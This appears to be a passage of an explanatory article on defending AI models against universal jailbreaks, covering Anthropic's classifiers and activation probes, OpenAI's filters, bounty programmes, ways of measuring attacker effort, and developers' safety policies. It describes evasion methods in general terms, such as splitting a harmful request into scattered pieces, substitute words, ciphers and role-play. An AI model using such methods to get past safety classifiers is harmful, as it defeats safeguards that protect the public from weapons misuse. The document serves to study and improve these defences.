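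Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own refused 14% of the attempts, while the system with classifiers refused over 95%. Up to about 280 individual attempts still succeeded, but no single technique got answers to all ten questions, so there was no universal jailbreak on this test.

The test was limited to attacks fixed in advance. Some were new and some targeted classifiers specifically, but none could be changed after failing. Human attackers can adapt, and so can search programs like Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which later evaded Anthropic's classifiers.

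The output classifiers did better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. Anthropic suggests that the outputs may have looked familiar even when the inputs did not, since a new way of asking doesn't necessarily produce a new kind of answer. It also suggests that many of the unfamiliar attacks damaged the model's answers, which may have made them look more suspicious. Both reasons support checking outputs, though the second becomes weaker as models get better at answering disguised questions.

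Another test measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts from the human red-teaming. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a helpful-only model and 14% on the normal safety-trained one. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because many red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters, so their prompts did not produce the harmful answers even from a model without safeguards.

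### What the first version cost

The prototype that human red-teamers attacked would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, too much for practical use. The later chemical-weapons classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, an increase that Sharma and colleagues describe as not statistically significant. A classifier for the different set of dangerous topics used in the human red-teaming had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, so the lower figure partly reflects a narrower list of forbidden topics.

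Chemists would have noticed more refusals. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The false-positive rate was 1.5% on a standard set of school and university chemistry questions, but 26% on a set of very difficult ones. Larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones were not capable enough at chemistry.

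The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Conversations averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so most of this cost presumably came from having a second model read the input. Instructing Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a classifier, with no extra training, cost more, refused more harmless traffic and caught fewer attacks.

A developer is likely to loosen a filter that is too expensive to run or that customers complain about, so both problems matter for security. How strict a filter should be also depends on how dangerous the model is. For Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic accepted many more false positives in return for a larger safety margin.

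### The second version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing found in the pair of classifiers. Attackers could hide a harmful request from the input classifier by scattering pieces of it through harmless material and having the model put them together. They could also have the model answer in substitute words or metaphors. An answer about "flour" looks harmless to an output classifier that never saw the request in which "flour" stood for a restricted chemical.

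These attacks made the model less capable, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, compared with 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Anthropic reasonably concluded that attackers could probably find versions that reduced the model's capability less.

It replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This needed no new kind of training, because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. In human red-teaming, attackers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt as with the old design. But the new system cost 50% more to run, because a larger model now read the answers.

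Anthropic reduced the compute needed by using a cascade of two classifiers. A lightweight classifier checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one, which blocks it or lets it through. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because they only lead to a second check. About 10% of traffic went to the second stage. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a newer second-stage model accounted for a threefold reduction by itself, so the two-stage design was responsible for only part of the saving.

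Anthropic then replaced the lightweight classifier with a linear probe. The main model produces a large set of numbers, its activations, as it processes each token. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's comparison, a probe on a medium-sized open model needs roughly one twenty-thousandth of the computation per token that a small separate classifier needs.

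### Training a probe to wait for the evidence

Giving each answer a single label also causes a problem in training the probe. Two answers may begin with the same paragraph about laboratory safety, then one describes how to make a weapon while the other stays harmless. If every token counts equally in training, the probe's best prediction throughout the shared paragraph is a 50% chance of harm, although nothing in that paragraph is dangerous.

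Anthropic changed the loss so that tokens count more when the probe gives them a high score:

wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ / τ)

loss = Σ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(zₜ))

Here zₜ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, which prevents a single odd token from triggering a block. The function σ converts zₜ into a probability, and τ controls how strongly the high scores dominate. The probe can now give the safety paragraph a low score with almost no penalty, even in an answer that later becomes harmful. In a harmless answer, one confident false alarm receives most of the weight and a large penalty.

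In Anthropic's comparison, this method worked better than the cumulative maximum from the first version. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teaming, a probe that used every layer of the model let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did, but that matters less in a first stage.

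Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers. Anthropic chose the mixture using the same exchanges it used to measure performance, which slightly inflates the result, but an equal mixture did almost as well.

The final system runs the probe on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a Haiku classifier. For that portion, the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Anthropic tried the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic for a month starting in December 2025.

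| System | Computing cost, with the older design as 100% | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the compute the older classifiers used. If those still added about 24% to the compute needed to run the main model, the new system would add less than 1%. Anthropic's claimed fortyfold saving is relative to the exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four designs.

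Better tuning of the older design achieved most of the reduction in refusals. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, with the 0.38% in its 2025 paper, but its own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the cascade did. Lower cost is the stronger result, because it makes screening every conversation on a popular model practical.

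### OpenAI's layered filters

OpenAI also used two-stage filters in 2025. The first stage of its biology filters for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, like that of its later cyber filter for GPT-5.5, checked only whether a conversation was on the sensitive topic. Sharma and colleagues point out that Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of a jailbreak or harmful content.

Recognising a topic is probably easier than recognising bad intent, so OpenAI's first stage should be harder to fool with a jailbreak prompt. To avoid the second stage, an attacker has to hide that the conversation is about biology at all. However, every ordinary biology question also goes to the second stage, which uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage sends on fewer of these questions, but it has to make a finer distinction with a much simpler classifier.

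The two companies' designs have since become more alike. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that two versions of the model, Sol and Terra, run with activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity in sensitive fields and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the system pauses the answer until a separate check blocks it or lets it continue. Other software looks for suspicious patterns across several conversations, which could expose an attacker whose individual requests all look harmless.

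OpenAI's stated reasoning is close to the argument from long tasks. The company says that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that its safeguards place barriers along the whole chain. It has also specifically targeted reusable attacks, and says that for GPT-5.6 it improved its coverage of universal jailbreaks found by automated red-teaming.

OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. This ratio is a poor measure of the safeguards' accuracy, since "potentially harmful" includes much of what defenders do. OpenAI acknowledges that blocking is inconvenient and lets blocked users retry on a less capable model.

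For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more effort into training the main model to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 2025, Anthropic measured a much smaller gain from safety training, which reduced successful attacks only from 16% to 14%.

However, the comparison with Sol may make Astra look better than it should. OpenAI's system card says that attacking models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests specifically to defeat earlier OpenAI models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so results on that half are better evidence that the refusals generalise. OpenAI also ran these tests without the production classifiers, so they measure only one layer of defence, not how often an attack would get past the whole system.

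## Attacker effort as the measure of a defence

Testers can measure a defence by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted jailbreaks that get through, or by the effort an attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak. Attack success rates are easy to compute and useful for comparing layers of defence, but they don't show whether an attack is reusable. Suppose two models each let through 100 of the same 10,000 recorded jailbreaks, a success rate of 1%. On the first model, all 100 successes use one wrapper that works on any request. On the second, they are unrelated flukes. Anyone who finds the wrapper can use the first model almost as if it had no safeguards.

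Success rates also go out of date, because a fixed set of attacks contains only known methods. Shortly before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its StrongREJECT-based jailbreak test with a harder one in which the attacker adapts during the conversation.

Some testers partly account for effort by reporting the success rate within a fixed number of tries. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests models privately for AI developers, launched a self-funded public Frontier Hazard Tracker in December. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives its results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Within 15 attacks, the success rate was 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under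 sustained pressure, so a success rate for single attempts probably understates what a persistent attacker can do.

For universal jailbreaks, testers usually go further and estimate the hours or dollars needed to find the first one.

### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

Before publishing its first classifiers, Anthropic ran a two-month bounty on a prototype. The company received 800 applications and invited 405 people, most of whom had jailbroken models before. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants knew roughly how the system worked. They had to find a single jailbreak that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten CBRN queries.

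Participants submitted 113 reports, of which 85 were valid. No report contained answers to all ten queries, even at half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. At full detail, the best report contained answers to five. Because attackers can combine jailbreaks, Anthropic also pooled each participant's reports, and the most successful participant then had answers to six.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it, because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable for a study of classifiers, but a real attacker would still have got the information.

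From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of the same model in a public demonstration with eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did after that. Anthropic judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had used a universal jailbreak. It considered another entrant's jailbreak borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer and substantially change the prompt for some other questions. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words.

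Sharma and colleagues put the effort behind the universal jailbreak in the demonstration at about 3,700 hours by 339 participants, but this counts only people who passed at least one level. Including everyone who tried raises the total to more than 10,000 hours by 13,960 users.

Several factors may explain why the demonstration produced a universal jailbreak and the bounty didn't. The demonstration covered only chemical weapons, and it presumably used less strict classifiers than the bounty's prototype, which was too strict for practical use. Participants in the demonstration also learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, while the bounty allowed one retry per report. Outside a contest, an attacker would have to test an answer by following it in a laboratory. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them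 after spotting an attack.

The difference may also be luck. By Anthropic's estimate, participants in the bounty spent 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour, that result is compatible at 95% confidence with an average as low as about 1,600 hours per find. One find in 3,700 hours is compatible with any average from about 660 hours to more than 100,000. These ranges overlap too much for the two results to show that either system was stronger.

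### How testers count the hours

Anthropic estimated the hours participants spent on the bounty from its usage logs. It divided time into blocks of equal length, counted the blocks in which a participant sent at least one request, and multiplied that count by the block length. With ten-minute blocks, requests at 2:01 and 2:09 would count as ten minutes of work, but requests at 2:09 and 2:11 would count as twenty.

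Anthropic chose the length by surveying 69 participants about their hours and picking the value that best reproduced their total. It repeated the calculation on many random resamples of the survey, which gave a mean estimate of 4,720 hours and a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Its headline figure of more than 3,000 hours is based on the cautious, lower end of that interval.

Some participants may have used software to send requests while they did something else. This was a small problem, since leaving out suspiciously fast traffic changed the mean by less than 150 hours. A larger problem is that participants may have overstated their hours, which would make the whole estimate too high. Respondents received a flat $50 for the survey to reduce the incentive to exaggerate.

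Even an exact total of hours would be a poor measure of the participants' skill. The total averages about 26 hours per active participant. If 100 people with no real chance of success each spend 40 hours on a model, they add 4,000 hours to the total, but an expert who joined them might still succeed within a week. The total is evidence of how well a defence resists experts only if enough experts took part and tried hard. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks with better incentives.

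Total hours also depend on what attackers know at the start, whether they share methods, and what feedback they get. Someone who adapts a published jailbreak benefits from earlier work that nobody recorded, and people who exchange methods should progress faster than people working alone. An attacker who could see the classifier's numerical score would learn from each failure whether the last change had helped, so hours from testers who saw only that a request was blocked would overstate the work that attacker needs.

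### Red teaming the second version

For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues ran similar bounties on four designs, with eight CBRN queries. They also counted partial successes, because universal jailbreaks were too rare to use for comparing the designs. A "high-risk" jailbreak gets answers to more than five of the eight queries, with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

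| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only one success. If the system were no better than the oldest design, we would expect 3.7 successes in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. However, Anthropic raised the top reward and gave participants sample questions and grading rubrics before it tested the last two designs. Better-informed and better-paid attackers should have found more jailbreaks, so the newer designs may have improved by more than the rates suggest.

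Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. By the same reasoning as for the first bounty, this is compatible with an average of one universal jailbreak every 580 hours. Participants made about 114 attempts an hour, so software probably sent many of them, and these hours aren't equivalent to hours spent typing prompts by hand.

The successful attackers' own times were far shorter than the totals. Four jailbreaks got half-detailed answers to all eight queries from the oldest design, and their finders reported an average of 27 hours of work. The only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. A developer could therefore truthfully report thousands of hours of attack on a defence that successful attackers beat in less than a working week on average. The successful attackers' time is more relevant to a skilled attacker, although it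 leaves out everyone who worked just as long and failed.

The cascade's results are the best evidence that hours of crowd testing can't replace hours of expert testing. No jailbreak in the bounty got fully detailed answers to all eight queries, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Expert effort at the UK AI Security Institute

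The UK AI Security Institute uses its own specialists to test systems, which removes some of the uncertainty about attackers' skill. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so only the effort required can distinguish one system from another.

The report compares two unnamed models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that got the first model to answer a range of requests for help with biological misuse. Finding one for the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

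The comparison shows that a developer can greatly increase the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak. It is a poor measure of how fast the field is improving, because it covers only two models, each searched once, and a lucky guess could have shortened either search.

The 40-fold difference arises partly because the expert only had to find and apply a public jailbreak for the first model, but had to invent a new method for the second. The 10 minutes on the first model therefore leave out the time someone else spent discovering the jailbreak. If somebody published the new method, the next attacker on the second model might also need only minutes.

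Effort varies just as much within a single period. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the effort at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He also reports that models with public weights are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models are not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes most of the difference to how much work developers put into their defences.

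UK AISI's universal cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5, from April 2026, took six hours, slightly less than the seven hours for the best-defended model in the earlier comparison. The earlier figure was for biology, which developers usually protect most heavily, so the lower figure for cyber doesn't mean that defences had stopped improving. A cyber jailbreak that takes hours may well be an improvement on 2025.

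### What a search costs in dollars

FAR.AI measures effort in money. It collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as an invented persona, a faked earlier conversation or a text encoding, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested them in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per field. Those that worked on at least half were tested on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tested on the full set of 72. This process loses few universal jailbreaks, because even one that only just meets the 75% threshold for universality has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage.

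| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower limits, since the search found nothing. An attacker repeating this kind of search would probably have to spend at least that much, and might never succeed.

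*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates the result for Grok. It says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every field, but a jailbreak had to work in only one field to count, and none worked in biology. A cyber jailbreak for Grok cost $24.

The dollar amounts cover what the AI company charges for use of its model. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, which took skilled people time to build, and FAR.AI says they are not market prices. If the same share of attacks succeeds against two models, the more expensive one will look harder to break. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts in all, so an attacker doing the same would risk having accounts banned. For these reasons, the hundredfold gap between models is more useful than the individual amounts.

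In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible, since it leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. The results for GPT-5.5 suggest how much this omission matters. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. About two months later, around the end of June 2026, FAR.AI found none in any field, including cyber. OpenAI had changed the safeguards in between, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a model can resist all 1,500 of FAR.AI's prompts and still be jailbroken by an expert within a day.

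FAR.AI presents its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, as a floor. A developer meets it if no known or "readily discoverable" version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. Every defence it calls for, including filters on inputs and outputs and monitors that read the model's reasoning, is publicly documented and already in use at some large developer, so failing the standard is good evidence of neglect. Passing it is only weak evidence of security. The definition doesn't set a minimum number of hours or dollars that an attacker must spend, so people could disagree about what counts as readily discoverable.

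### How much a run of failures rules out

FAR.AI's 1,000 random combinations make it possible to work out what a complete lack of success implies. If each random combination has probability p of being a universal jailbreak, the chance that all 1,000 fail is:

chance of no success = (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If each attack attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 5% when p is about 0.3%. A tester who sees no success in 1,000 attempts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 0.3%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so 10,000 attempts without a success would lower it to 0.03%.

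A limit of 0.3% shows that universal jailbreaks are uncommon among the more than 100 million possible combinations, but it still allows for about 300,000 of them. If the rate were that high, an attacker trying combinations at random would need about 333 attempts on average, which software can easily make.

The limit also applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool in the same way. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 46% of those the expert chose from the same building blocks. An attacker who adapts to each refusal doesn't draw from a fixed pool, because each attempt depends on the ones before it, so a thousand failures with prepared prompts set no limit on that attacker's chances.

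### From effort to risk

Extra effort for the attacker is valuable only if it makes a catastrophe less likely. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes how a developer might connect the two in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The paper's hypothetical developer has red-teamers estimate the effort needed to get past the safeguards, puts that estimate into a model of how far the effort would discourage misuse, and keeps updating the result while the AI system is in use.

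A much simpler version of the calculation is:

added catastrophes per year = would-be attackers × share who get past the safeguards × added chance of success for each

Suppose that 1,000 people a year want a model's help with a weapon, and that the help raises each one's chance of causing a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. If a jailbreak takes 10 minutes to find, perhaps 80% of them get one, and the expected number of added catastrophes is 0.08 a year. If it takes days of skilled work, perhaps 5% do, and the number falls to 0.005. (All of these figures are invented.)

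Each part of the calculation is hard to estimate. Nobody knows how many people would try, or how many would give up after an hour or a week. The time red-teamers take is also an uncertain guide to how long a real attacker would take. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar jailbreak, which is reassuring if most would-be attackers are novices. The added chance of success depends on uplift, and the 2025 laboratory trial left a wide range of possible values for it, even for that year's models.

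The calculation also assumes that each attacker has to find a jailbreak alone. In the example, 50 people a year find one. Suppose one of them posts theirs online and it works for everyone for a tenth of the year, about five weeks. If attempts are spread evenly, 100 people try during those weeks. Five would have succeeded anyway, so another 95 succeed because of the post. The total rises from 50 to 145 and the expected number of catastrophes almost triples, although the effort needed to discover a jailbreak hasn't changed.

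The time a developer takes to learn of a jailbreak and block it can therefore matter as much as the time an attacker needs to find it. If the developer in the example blocked the posted jailbreak in half the time, about 48 extra people would get through instead of 95. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

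Attackers can also switch to another model. If a jailbreak costs more than $14,000 to find on one model and $58 on another that is nearly as capable, the stronger defence mostly diverts attackers to the weaker one. A strong defence prevents much more harm when the protected model can do something dangerous that no poorly defended model can. A safety case for a single model could therefore be correct about that model and still overstate how much safer its safeguards make the public.

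That advantage is temporary, because the cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the leading models are still worthwhile because they delay dangerous abilities becoming cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use the delay to prepare.

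## How developers wrote the aim into policies and bounties

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. Under the October 2024 version, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons could be released only if its safeguards were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. Anthropic called this condition the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Deployment Standard.

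Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reprints the standard, which requires the company to map the threats, build several layers of defence, repair breaches promptly, monitor the results and vet any users who get looser safeguards. Its red teaming has to show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. The word "consistently" favours blocking reusable attacks over one-off bypasses. But the standard doesn't mention universal jailbreaks, and it doesn't set a pass mark or a required number of testing hours. Anthropic says the right pass mark depends on how well it can detect and repair jailbreaks.

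Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, though it had not established this. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

### How Anthropic interpreted its own standard

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that "robust" has more than one reasonable interpretation. A strict reading would require Anthropic to guard against every path to harm or stop every attack. Anthropic decided that the standard required "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths. It argued that almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak when it made the commitment, and that the purpose of the standard was to end that.

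This reading is defensible, because a standard that requires quick repairs assumes that some attacks will succeed. However, Anthropic published this reading the month it released Opus 4, when a stricter one could have delayed the launch.

Anthropic accepted that narrow jailbreaks would remain. It did not design the protections to stop someone extracting a single, commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It expected attackers to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it provisionally left threats that don't involve such prolonged use out of its main analysis. It acknowledged that a novice might get a detailed plan in one short session and then carry it out over months without the model. Anthropic thought this less likely, but claimed less protection against it.

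Anthropic also estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would exist on at most one day in every five to ten. That would happen if, for example, a new one appeared every 50 days and Anthropic took five to ten days to block it. The company expected to make most repairs within one to ten days. In a test on about 16,000 recorded prompts, it trained a classifier on variations of earlier attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation took an hour or two, but deploying the new classifier could take days.

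Anthropic thought an attacker was unlikely to find a universal jailbreak and keep it private for long, because bounty participants and other red-teamers would probably find it too. This is one of the weaker steps in its case, because if many different universal jailbreaks exist, red-teamers could report dozens of them without finding the one an attacker is using.

The focus on universal jailbreaks also affected Anthropic's rules for protecting model weights from theft. A week before the Opus 4 launch, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand. One of its reasons was that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through stolen weights.

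### What the 2026 policy kept and dropped

Under its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its reason, given in the July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

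The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, including bounties, red teaming and classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. It recommends that every leading developer make a strong case that its safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". For models that could replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon, the case should cover well-funded teams as well as individuals. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation for known weapons but doesn't guarantee it.

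Anthropic's rewritten policy keeps the aim of blocking reusable attacks but mostly drops the promise to hold back a model until the company has achieved it. Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. Anthropic's argument has some force for jailbreaks, since attackers can switch to a less protected model. But if every developer reasoned this way, they would all end up with the standards of the least careful one.

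Some supporting measures have changed too. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that it had given less priority to searching stored conversations for jailbreaks because the results were not useful enough to act on. In 2025 it had counted this search towards meeting the standard. Anthropic had also agreed to allow one life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers. A few hundred other users had exemptions, not counting those under its separate product for the US government.

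People with unfiltered access don't need a jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a larger gap, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Its contractors had used models without the biological weapons filters for eleven months. A developer can therefore make universal jailbreaks very hard to develop and still leave other routes to the same answers.

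### OpenAI's conditions and the European code

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework, which defines the High and Critical ratings. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may release a model rated High only when its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical, as GPT-6 Astra later was in cybersecurity, also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's own safety advisers assess whether the safeguards are sufficient, and its leaders make the decision. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy has had a similar provision since 2026.

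OpenAI first applied the High safeguards for biology in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks in a web browser. OpenAI's framework lets the company combine resistance to jailbreaks with monitoring and restricted access, so finding a universal jailbreak doesn't automatically block a release. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 although UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks and couldn't confirm the fix. Anthropic also launched Opus 4 after testers had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which it said it had fixes for.

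Developers who sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to safety measures that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. "Sufficiently" is as open to interpretation as Anthropic's "robust", but the EU's AI Office can challenge a developer's interpretation. Meta announced that month that it would not sign the code.

### What the bounties pay for

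A developer that offers a bounty has to be more precise, because it must decide which jailbreaks earn money. Anthropic's first bounty for universal jailbreaks, which began in August 2024, offered up to $15,000. By May 2025 rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, and by February 2026 the maximum was $45,000.

Anthropic pays more for jailbreaks that get the model to answer more of the company's questions and answer them better. It also pays something for partial successes to keep people taking part, and an average of more than 100 researchers a month have done so since May 2025. Under its rules for 2025 and for GPT-5.5, OpenAI promised the main prize only to the first person with a complete solution, and could give smaller awards at its discretion. Anyone who reported another universal jailbreak after that had no guarantee of being paid.

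| Programme | Who may enter | What wins the main reward | Main reward | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology (as of February 2026) | Approved researchers | A new universal jailbreak, tested on eight questions | Up to $45,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Invited or approved researchers | First single prompt to get all ten questions answered | $25,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
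| OpenAI, GPT-5 (August 2025) | Invited or approved researchers | The same, without triggering moderation | $25,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Invited or approved researchers | The same, with five questions | $25,000, later $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, continuing programme (from July 2026) | Approved researchers | A universal jailbreak of a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
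| Anthropic, cyber (2026) | Anyone | No reward offered | None | Publication allowed once the timing is agreed |

The rewards are less generous than Anthropic's estimate of $520 an hour. Anthropic calculated that figure for a $26,000 jailbreak that takes a skilled person 50 hours, which was the average for the four people who completed its public demonstration. Spread over the roughly 3,700 hours of effort behind the one clear universal jailbreak, $26,000 comes to about $7 an hour, plus whatever participants earn for partial successes.

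Criminal buyers might pay more for a universal jailbreak than developers do. Anthropic says it will watch for black markets in jailbreaks and may raise its rewards if it finds that universal jailbreaks are worth more than it pays.

The two companies' bounties also differ in timing. Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic tested its ASL-3 classifiers in a bounty on an older model, then moved the bounty to Opus 4. It says it generally runs a dedicated bounty before making a significant change to the classifiers. OpenAI opened applications for the GPT-5.5 bounty on 23 April 2026, the day it published the model's system card. According to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*, testing began five days later and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding app. That bounty therefore couldn't have informed the decision to release the model, though its results could still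 improve the safeguards.

Anthropic may come to depend less on outsiders. Its 2026 policy set a goal for its internal red-teamers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants together. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met this goal, after comparing an automated system with that year's bounties on the same eight questions and three generations of biological weapons classifiers. An automated system can test every new classifier quickly, but it also means that the company whose safeguards are being tested does more of the testing itself.

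### Complaints about reporting and grading

Someone who finds a universal jailbreak outside a bounty often has nowhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading developers had a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Users can mark an answer as unsafe, but they can't describe the method that produced it, and they get no acknowledgement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's reasoning, arguing that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Anthropic's test on recorded prompts supports their argument, although Anthropic also expects some attacks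 to need weeks or months of work.

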